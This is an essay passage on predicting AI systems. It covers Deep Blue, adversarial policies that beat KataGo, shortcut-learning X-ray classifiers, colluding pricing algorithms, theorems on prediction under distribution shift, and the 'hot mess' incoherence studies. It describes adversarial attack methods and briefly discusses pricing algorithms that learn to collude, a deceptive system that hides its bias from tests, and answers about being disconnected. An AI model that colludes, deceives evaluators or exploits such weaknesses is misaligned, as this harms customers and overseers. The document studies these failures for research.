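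A bug caused the move. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told the radio producer Stephanie Foo (2014) in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that the bug made the machine switch at the last second from a move that would prolong the game to a completely different one. An online discussion of the incident quotes a matching account from *Behind Deep Blue*, by the machine's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. In that account, Deep Blue was going to give check with a rook, and the same bug had made a related version throw away a pawn in a training match. A programmer fixed the bug that night.

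The evidence that the move affected Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell calls this his theory and says he doesn't know whether it is true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on him. Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, also dismisses it as speculation.

There is better evidence that Kasparov misjudged the machine in the second game, where he understood its goal but was wrong about how it would pursue it. Greengard says that Kasparov set a trap that computers usually fell for, but Deep Blue avoided it and played a very strong move. Kasparov's expectation was reasonable, since a 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn, reproduced by Friedel, noted that most chess programs would have gone straight for material at about this point. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine,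 but Hyatt points to Deep Blue's log for its 37th move, which shows an ordinary search. The search rated the expected queen move highest until it looked one step deeper. That move's rating then fell from 0.55 to 0.32 of a pawn, and Deep Blue switched to a quiet bishop move rated at 0.37.

He then seems to have made the opposite mistake. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, a blunder that might have let him save the game, though at least one later analyst disputes this. Greengard describes him as thinking that the computer would never allow a draw, so there couldn't be one. Deep Blue hadn't detected the danger either, since its rating in the log still put it more than a pawn and a half ahead. Kasparov was right to expect the machine to play for a win, but that was not a reason to trust a particular move more than the position on the board.

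### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

Expecting a strong system to reach its goal can also be a serious mistake, as research on KataGo showed. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed while an adversary played against it and learned from the results. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

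The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

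The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected version of KataGo. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

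The adversary is a very poor Go player. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so it should almost never lose to an amateur.

Observers still attribute the right goal to KataGo in these games. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, KataGo is playing to win but misjudges the position. For most of the game it typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Knowing that KataGo plays to win, and nearly always does, would not reveal this weakness. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

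Once people knew about the particular flaw in how KataGo judges positions, they could predict its defeat very well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, with no help from a computer. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

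The flaw has been hard to remove. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. This made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary, but the adversary began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts more directly.

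| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
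| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack that doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from capturing one back. The mistake is especially odd because the network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

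The defences helped to some extent. The separately trained attack in the table won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, and defending against any one fixed adversary takes little compute. But the defended programs did not learn the general lesson that a human beginner picks up from a short explanation, and each could still be beaten by a variation on the same trick. Since the vision transformer had the weakness too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against an equal that reasons the same way may rarely encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

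Despite these results, the prediction that KataGo will win is still almost certainly right when its opponent plays normal Go. That prediction fails when the opponent has searched for the program's weak points, and an observer who knows only KataGo's goal can't tell which kind of opponent it is facing.

### X-ray classifiers that learned the wrong cues

Medical image classifiers are a good test of whether goals make AI systems hard to predict. Like the spam filter, they turn one input into one output and pursue no goal, so they should cause fewer surprises if goals were the source of the difficulty.

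Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that their classifiers could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such classifiers relied on features unrelated to the disease. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists some of these features: the markers for the left and right sides of the body, other annotations, and the borders of the image.

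This was almost inevitable because images of infected patients often came from different sources than images of uninfected ones. If one hospital puts its side marker in the top corner and another puts it at the bottom, a classifier can reduce its loss by learning to tell the hospitals apart, without learning anything about lungs.

In the 2021 version of their study, DeGrave and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave a higher score to a random image from an infected patient than to a random image from an uninfected one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The rate was about 99% on new images from the sources used in training, but only between 70% and 80% on images from other hospitals. A doctor who assumed that the classifier detected COVID-19 could therefore predict its answers well at a hospital that had supplied training images, but would often be wrong elsewhere.

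Testing at a second hospital wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a misleading cue may work there too, letting the classifier pass the test. Someone who knew where the training images came from had a better chance of predicting the failure than someone who knew only that the classifier had no goal.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a similar, imaginary case. A bank uses a machine learning system to recommend mortgage applications and hides the applicants' race from it, but the system still rejects black applicants who are as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts. An auditor might find that it relies on addresses, which are related to race. Finding this is fairly easy if the system uses a simple method such as a decision tree, but may be almost impossible if it uses a complicated neural network. Rejected applicants can't predict or understand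 the system's decisions, even though it has no prejudice and no interest in who gets a house.

### Pricing algorithms that learned not to compete

Pricing algorithms have goals, at least on the behavioural account, but nobody thinks they want the profit, which goes to their owners. If a lack of self-interest made systems predictable, we should easily be able to predict what happens when two pricing algorithms compete.

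Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. In the main version, two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to supply. In each round, each seller's algorithm chose one of 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous round. Each algorithm had to learn an estimate for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, or 3,375 estimates in all. Both used Q-learning, with their own profit as the reward and a discount factor of 0.95. They often tried prices at random at first, and did so less often over time. They had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

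If the two sellers compete in the ordinary way, each charges about 1.47 and earns about 0.22 a round. If they act together as a monopolist, each charges about 1.92 and earns about 0.34. The researchers measured where the algorithms ended up between these two levels:

profit gain = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit the algorithms earned, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. Over a wide range of settings, the average gain was usually between 70% and 90%. At 85%, each seller earns about 0.22 + 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.32 a round. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

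To find out what was keeping prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round. The other algorithm cut its price in the next round. Both then gradually raised their prices back to near the old level within several rounds. This response nearly always made undercutting unprofitable. For example, a seller that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price of 1.92 can earn at most about 0.41 in that round, 0.07 more than before. But just one round at competitive prices afterwards costs it 0.12, or 0.11 after discounting.

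Knowing the algorithms' goal would not have been enough to predict this. Economists had long known that patient sellers who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels, provided that each responds to undercutting in the right way. All of these prices are compatible with maximising long-term profit. Many doubted that simple algorithms would learn to charge the high prices without being instructed to, and the only way to find out was to run them.

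Critics question how much the simulation reveals about real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, emphasise that the algorithms learn slowly, needing hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. A shop that changes its prices once a day would take almost 1,400 years to complete 500,000 rounds. A seller could train an algorithm in a simulation first, but it would then have learned to deal with simulated rivals, and real ones may respond differently.

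Others doubt that the algorithms learned to use threats. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attribute high prices largely to the algorithms ending their experiments before discovering that lower prices would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, had algorithms also update their estimates for prices they had not charged, by calculating what those prices would have earned. Market prices then ended up much closer to competitive levels.

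These objections weaken the case that pricing algorithms are already colluding everywhere, but they also add to the evidence that an algorithm's goal is a poor guide to its prices. The algorithms in these studies all sought profit, and whether customers paid a competitive price depended on details of how the algorithms learned.

Evidence from real markets is less direct. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, inferring which had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. After adoption, margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. We would expect this if the software reduced competition, although the data don't show which algorithms the stations used or whether they punished undercutting.

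By 2025 the debate had widened to include high prices that don't depend on punishment. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, analysed a market in which one seller uses a standard learning algorithm and the other does as well as it can against that algorithm. They proved that prices can end up well above the competitive level even if the second seller's strategy ignores what its rival charges and so contains no threat. A regulator who inspected either program for signs of collusion might find nothing wrong. Legislators have so far concentrated on software that competitors share. A California law in force since January 2026, for example, restricts the use of common pricing algorithms in agreements that limit competition. It is much less clear what the law should do about separate algorithms that reach high prices without an agreement.

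### Are goals what make systems hard to predict?

The third premise of the popular argument is that AI systems are hard to predict because they pursue their own goals. The table compares what an informed observer could have predicted about each system before anyone had studied its particular faults.

| System | Does it have a goal? | Its next output | The result | Its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
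| Pocket calculator | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| X-ray classifier | Probably not | At familiar hospitals | At familiar hospitals | No |
| Thermostat | Barely | If the room's temperature is known | Yes, if the heating is strong enough | Mostly |
| Deep Blue | Yes | Seldom | Only as a tendency | No |
| KataGo | Yes | Seldom | Yes, against normal play | No |
| Competing pricing algorithms | Yes | Poorly while they are learning | Only within a wide range | No |

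A system can be predictable or unpredictable whether or not it has a goal. The calculator and the X-ray classifier both lack goals, but only the calculator is reliably predictable. KataGo's results in normal games are easier to forecast than those of the pricing algorithms, though both systems clearly have goals.

A comparison between two chess programs counts even more directly against the premise. Suppose one program has no goal and picks at random from 30 legal moves, while the other is a strong engine playing to win. An observer has a 1 in 30 chance of guessing the random program's next move, but about a 1 in 6 chance of guessing the engine's, because the engine's goal rules out most moves. The engine's results are easy to predict, and so are the random program's, since it will lose to almost anybody.

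A system that pursues a goal with more skill than the observer will find actions the observer would never have thought of, and will change them as circumstances change. This is a good reason to worry if the observer cares how the system reaches the goal, and not just whether it does. For example, a pricing algorithm's owner might be happy with any route to a profit except one that keeps prices artificially high. The worry applies whether or not the goal is the system's own.

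The surprises in these cases had other causes: a programming error in Deep Blue, positions that KataGo had rarely practised, side markers on X-rays, and two learning algorithms adapting to each other. An observer could have looked for any of these without first deciding whether the system wanted anything.

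## Predicting a system in situations it has not met

The X-ray classifiers and the CoinRun agent failed in new situations because they had learned the wrong things in training. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or observed and those it now meets. Such a shift can prevent an observer from predicting a system even if the system learned nothing wrong and the observer knows its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves exactly when this happens for one common type of shift.

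### What past behaviour can rule out

Their proof gives the observer several advantages:

- The system always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own world model, meaning its picture of what causes what.
- The observer can measure that utility, so there is no doubt about the goal.
- The world model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer watched the system. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
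- The observer knows how often each outcome followed each action in that environment.

The system doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a model, as long as it behaves as if it had one.

Suppose someone fixes a variable that used to vary by itself. Bellot and colleagues call the system weakly predictable in this new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

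Their first theorem gives the condition for ruling out an action. In the simplest case, each action either succeeds (*Y* = 1) or fails, and the system has no other information about the case in front of it. The observer can then rule out action *d*\* if and only if there is another action *d* for which

*P*_d(*z*, *Y* = 1) − [*P*_d\*(*z*, *Y* = 1) + 1 − *P*_d\*(*z*)] > 0

Here *z* is the value the variable now always has. Among past cases where the system took action *d*, *P*_d(*z*, *Y* = 1) is the share in which the variable equaled *z* and the action succeeded.

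The first term is the worst possible result of *d*. It counts the successes the observer has seen at this value and assumes that *d* would fail in all the other cases. The part in square brackets is the best possible result of *d*\*, which assumes that *d*\* would succeed in all the other cases. The observer can therefore rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result. The full theorem also covers systems that have more information about each case, by dividing each part by the largest share of cases that could fit that information.

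### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to cure as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the same level, one that some patients already have.

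The table shows which treatments work for each type. Models A and B are two world models that the system might have learned.

| Patient type | Has that blood pressure anyway? | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, model A | Works with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | No | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | No | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
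| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |
| Success rate of treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Success rate of treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, the models make the same predictions for every patient, so the system prefers treatment 1 with either model. The predictions also match for types 1 and 4 on the drug, which changes nothing for them. They differ only on how the other three types would respond at a blood pressure those patients have never had. For patients on the drug, the system will choose treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B. The observer knows that the system wants to cure patients and that its beliefs have been accurate so far, but still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

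The theorem shows that the problem is not limited to these two models. From what the observer has seen, treatment 0 could cure between 20% and 80% of patients on the drug, and treatment 1 between 40% and 100%. Treatment 1 might be better, since its range is higher, but the observer can't rule out either treatment because each one's worst possible cure rate is below the other's best. Treatment 1's worst rate is 40 percentage points below treatment 0's best, and treatment 0's worst is 80 points below treatment 1's best.

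### What would settle the question

The observer would know more if the new situation were more like those already observed. Suppose 90% of patients had the right blood pressure even without the drug, and that treatment 1 cured all of these patients while treatment 0 cured half of them. With the drug, treatment 1 would then cure at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could predict that the system would choose treatment 1.

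Knowing more about causes can also help. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients whose blood pressure the drug had changed would respond to treatment like patients who already had that blood pressure. Treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 would cure half. The observer could then predict the system's choice, provided the system's model also ruled out a hidden factor. Bellot and colleagues examine a weaker assumption, that there is no such factor among patients who are alike in some third respect, and show that it narrows the range of possibilities. Results from other environments also narrow the range. If both the system and the observer had data on patients taking the second drug, no uncertainty about the choice would remain.

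The observer can also be worse off than in the original example. The table gives the smallest possible advantage of each treatment over the other, as the system would evaluate it. A positive number would rule out the other treatment, while −1 means the observer learns nothing from the data.

| Situation | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
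| The system's beliefs were slightly inaccurate | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a substitute goal that agrees with at least 90% of recorded cures | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have that blood pressure, up from 40%, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but the observer doesn't know what | −1 | −1 |

The result in the last row holds for any data. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any action if the system learns that some variable will behave differently and the observer has no idea how. The row about a substitute goal describes a milder version of what happened in CoinRun. If the observer knew nothing about how the substitute related to the recorded cures, both numbers would again be −1.

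These limits apply to someone who has only records of past behaviour. The owner of a narrow system can often predict it better by testing a copy. A hospital could enter an imaginary patient on the second drug and see which treatment the system recommends. This works only if somebody thinks of the situation beforehand and can describe it to the system realistically. That is easier for a second drug than for the traps that beat the Go programs.

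The limits also matter more for some narrow systems than for others. A chess engine predicts the effects of its moves from the rules of chess, which are the same in new positions. A pricing algorithm that plans with a learned model of its market may find that the model doesn't hold in new situations. Suppose a hotel's algorithm has always seen strong demand when the hotel across the road charged more. Guests may switch when the rival is expensive, or festivals may fill both hotels and push up both prices. The bookings fit either explanation. If the rival now raises its prices permanently, an algorithm that has learned that guests switch will charge more, while one that has learned about the festivals will not, even though both have the same objective of maximizing profit.

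### Working back from behaviour to a goal

In the medical example, the observer knows the goal and has to work out the beliefs. Often an observer doesn't know the goal either. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this problem. These methods start with behaviour and look for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and produces behaviour.

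Behaviour depends on both a system's goal and how well the system pursues it. Imagine a chess program that always makes the worst move. It might have the goal of losing and pursue it very well. It might have the goal of winning but choose its moves in exactly the wrong way. Or it might have no goal and just follow a rule that produces these moves. All three explanations predict every move correctly, so watching more games will never show which one is right.

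Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that this principle isn't enough to infer a system's goals from its behavior. For example, we can say that the chess program wants to win and picks the best move for that goal, or that it wants to lose and picks the worst, and neither description is noticeably simpler. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same ambiguity, since it gives the top score to a mouse that always runs from the cheese.

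The ambiguity often does not affect prediction, because an opponent can expect the program to throw away its queen under any of the three explanations. It starts to matter when something changes. For example, correcting the part that selects moves will make the program very strong if its goal was to win, but not if its goal was to lose.

People usually know things about a narrow system that they couldn't learn from its behaviour alone. Anyone who can read a chess engine's code can see that it picks the move with the highest score, and can work out from the scoring rule what it is playing for. Someone who knows that a pricing algorithm uses Q-learning knows roughly how it turns rewards into prices, including the mistakes it is likely to make. It is much harder to work out what a person wants, because how they make decisions is just as uncertain.

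Some of a system's beliefs can't be inferred from its decisions even if its goal is known. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair from the system's own point of view if the system would expect the same result had the person belonged to a different group. Suppose a bank's system expects a 0.7 chance of a good result from lending to an applicant. Under their theorem, its estimate for the same applicant, had they belonged to another group, could be anything from 0 to 1. The difference could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Such a range always includes zero, so the decision may or may not be fair in this sense. An auditor can compare how often the bank lends to each group, but can't tell from those decisions whether the system treats group membership itself as a reason.

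### Whether one goal can describe the behaviour

All of this assumes that the system has a stable goal. Shea argues that agents don't get this stability automatically. For example, someone at a buffet who holds back because their friends would think less of them is weighing their desire for food against their desire for respect. If the weight they gave each goal changed from minute to minute, each action would undo the last, and they would achieve neither.

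Shea therefore thinks that agents need mechanisms to keep such trade-offs fairly consistent. The need grows as a system gets better at representing goals and working out how to reach them, because it then has more ways to undermine itself. Engineers have to build in these mechanisms or produce them by training. An account like Dennett's includes some coherence, since an observer can attribute a goal only where behaviour forms a consistent pattern. An account based on internal representations doesn't require that coherence, so a system could contain several real representations of goals, calculate skilfully with each of them, and still achieve very little.

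A hand-coded chess engine converts everything it scores, such as extra pieces and a safe king, into a single number, so its goals can't conflict. Trained systems may lack this unity even if their task is narrow. When the chess network played a quiet move instead of the winning sacrifice, another part of it often rated the sacrifice higher. A robot vacuum cleaner's separate rules for cleaning and charging could also conflict. If the charger were far enough from the dirty room, the robot might use most of each charge travelling between them.

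### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that more intelligent things are generally less coherent, which he called the "hot mess" theory. He tested it by surveying 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were studying for a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. The instructions described coherence in several ways: how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it was from "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Nobody ranked the list by both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein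 didn't tell them his theory.

The raters judged the more intelligent entries in each category to be less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes the relationship as strong for living creatures and machine learning models and moderate for institutions. Raters also considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Their rankings of intelligence were quite similar, but they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

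The list included a few task-specific models, which ranked oddly. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an online discussion of the survey, mentions that the raters put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, below an ant and below a linear classifier, a very simple program that sorts small pictures into ten categories. Yet few things pursue one fixed goal as clearly as a program that plays Go to win, and on most accounts a picture classifier has no goal at all. The raters were probably judging something else, such as how easily they could describe what each one does.

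Sohl-Dickstein himself raises the possibility that a crow is as coherent as a sea anemone and only looks less so because people understand fewer of its actions. Participants in the discussion add that simple things look coherent only in the places where we normally find them. A thermostat seems sensible until someone leaves a window open and it keeps the heating on. An oak tree short of water wouldn't learn to pull a lever to get it. How the list was compiled may also have affected the result for institutions. People tend to think of organisations that are notable for something, and either intelligence or coherence might make one notable. Organisations with neither would rarely be listed, which could make the two qualities look opposed even if they were unrelated.

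A less coherent system can still be more effective if it is more capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 30. One participant in the discussion argued that humans may be much less consistent than amoebas but still kill vast numbers of them whenever they pour bleach down a drain.

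### Steady errors and scattered errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times and asked whether they kept making the same mistake. They separated each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

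error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way. It is tempting to assume that a score of 1 means that the model answers at random, but a random guesser doesn't score 1. One version of the measure uses the Brier score, which treats an answer as a list of probabilities and adds up the squared differences from the correct list. Suppose a question has four options and the first is right, so the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0). A guesser names one option at random each time, with complete confidence. Its average answer is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which gives

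bias² = (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

Each guess puts 1 on one option and 0 on the others, so it is also 0.75 away from the average by this measure. The variance is therefore 0.75, the total error is 1.5, and the error-incoherence is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.

The same calculation gives some surprising results for other ways of answering.

| How the system answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
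|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of the four at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Gives every option a 25% chance each time | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The system with the highest score is usually right and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. The guesser and the system that gives every option a 25% chance have equally little information about the right answer, but only the guesser's answers vary. Error-incoherence therefore measures the composition of a system's errors. By itself, it does not show how large they are or how much information the system has about the right answer.

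Most of the study's main results use a related logarithmic measure, though the Brier score gave similar patterns. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in mid-2025, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about safety. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest, but it is still a good reason not to infer a stable wish to survive from a single reply.

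The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

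Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though these results were very noisy.

Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected from statistics. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. For the random guesser, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.75 to about 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. The averaged answer would be very consistent, but it would still be based on random guesses.

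### What critics and the researchers made of it

Hägele and colleagues concluded in a blog post that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They also warn that systems could still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that people trained into them.

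*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high incoherence score, which means that most of a model's error is variance, isn't reassuring. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score high even though its total error was tiny, and it might be extremely good at achieving its goal. According to the same objection, a rock, or a broken model that gave the same answer to everything, would count as perfectly coherent.

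One of the researchers replied that a model with far more variance than bias would still be preferable, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next. The researcher also apologised for parts of the blog post and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the composition of errors. A rock has no score until someone decides what it was supposed to achieve. The revision answers the complaint about the word "incoherence", but leaves open how much researchers can learn about a far more capable system from the composition of errors on examination questions.

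Another objection was that the paper emphasised cases where larger models became less coherent, although coherence stayed the same or improved in most comparisons. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better. The researchers still consider the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding, but it might be caused by the questions rather than the models. Perhaps some wrong answers can be reached only by a long argument, so long attempts end in a wider variety of answers.

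Critics also complained that the study left out systems that deceive people. The researcher replied that a deceptive system would reliably bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. But this is true only if the tests include situations where the deception has an effect. Otherwise, the system might make only ordinary, scattered errors.

Variation in a system's behavior can serve its goal. A program that plays rock, paper, scissors should choose each option at random a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Its moves would vary as much as possible, and this would be the best way available to pursue the goal of winning.

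### From language models to narrow systems

Many narrow systems do the same thing every time they receive the same input. If a spam filter sends a plumber's invoice to the junk folder once, it will do so again until someone changes the filter, so by the study's definition its error-incoherence is 0. The filter is consistent because its calculation contains no randomness, and this consistency is not evidence that it has a goal. It lets us predict what the filter will do with another copy of the invoice, but not with the first message from a different plumber.

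Varying the input slightly is a more useful test for such a system than repeating it. Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring coherence within a single domain by how well performance holds up when the task changes slightly or training uses a different random seed. If changing the date on the invoice makes the filter put the invoice in a different folder, the filter is inconsistent in a way that matters to its owner.

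One experiment in the study applies more directly because it used a narrow system. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a procedure that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking many small steps. The networks used no randomness when tested, so the researchers measured how much their results varied across 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The CoinRun agent showed the opposite pattern, but its training levels never separated the two possible goals, whereas these networks had examples of the correct step from all around the bowl.

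The study's explanation for why errors become more scattered over long tasks also applies to machines that don't use language. Small random errors add up unless something corrects them. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner estimates its position only by counting wheel turns, and each metre adds an independent error of about 1 centimetre. After 100 metres, its estimate will typically be wrong by about 10 centimetres, because the total error grows with the square root of the number of independent errors. Recognising a wall or its charger would let it correct the estimate. A thermostat doesn't accumulate errors this way because it bases each decision on a new temperature reading.

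The finding about longer reasoning probably doesn't apply to game programs that search. A language model builds each step on the ones before it, so an early mistake can change the rest of the attempt. A chess engine that searches for longer compares more alternatives and can abandon a move that turns out to be bad. KataGo made the same kind of mistake each time it lost to the ring attack after a long search.

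Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherence is unlikely to come as a surprise, because it would be obvious throughout a system's development, whereas a system that consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal might seem fine until the difference matters. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that incoherence would always be so obvious, but CoinRun supports the point about wrong goals. The agent made so few errors in its training levels that dividing them into bias and variance would have given no warning of what it did later.
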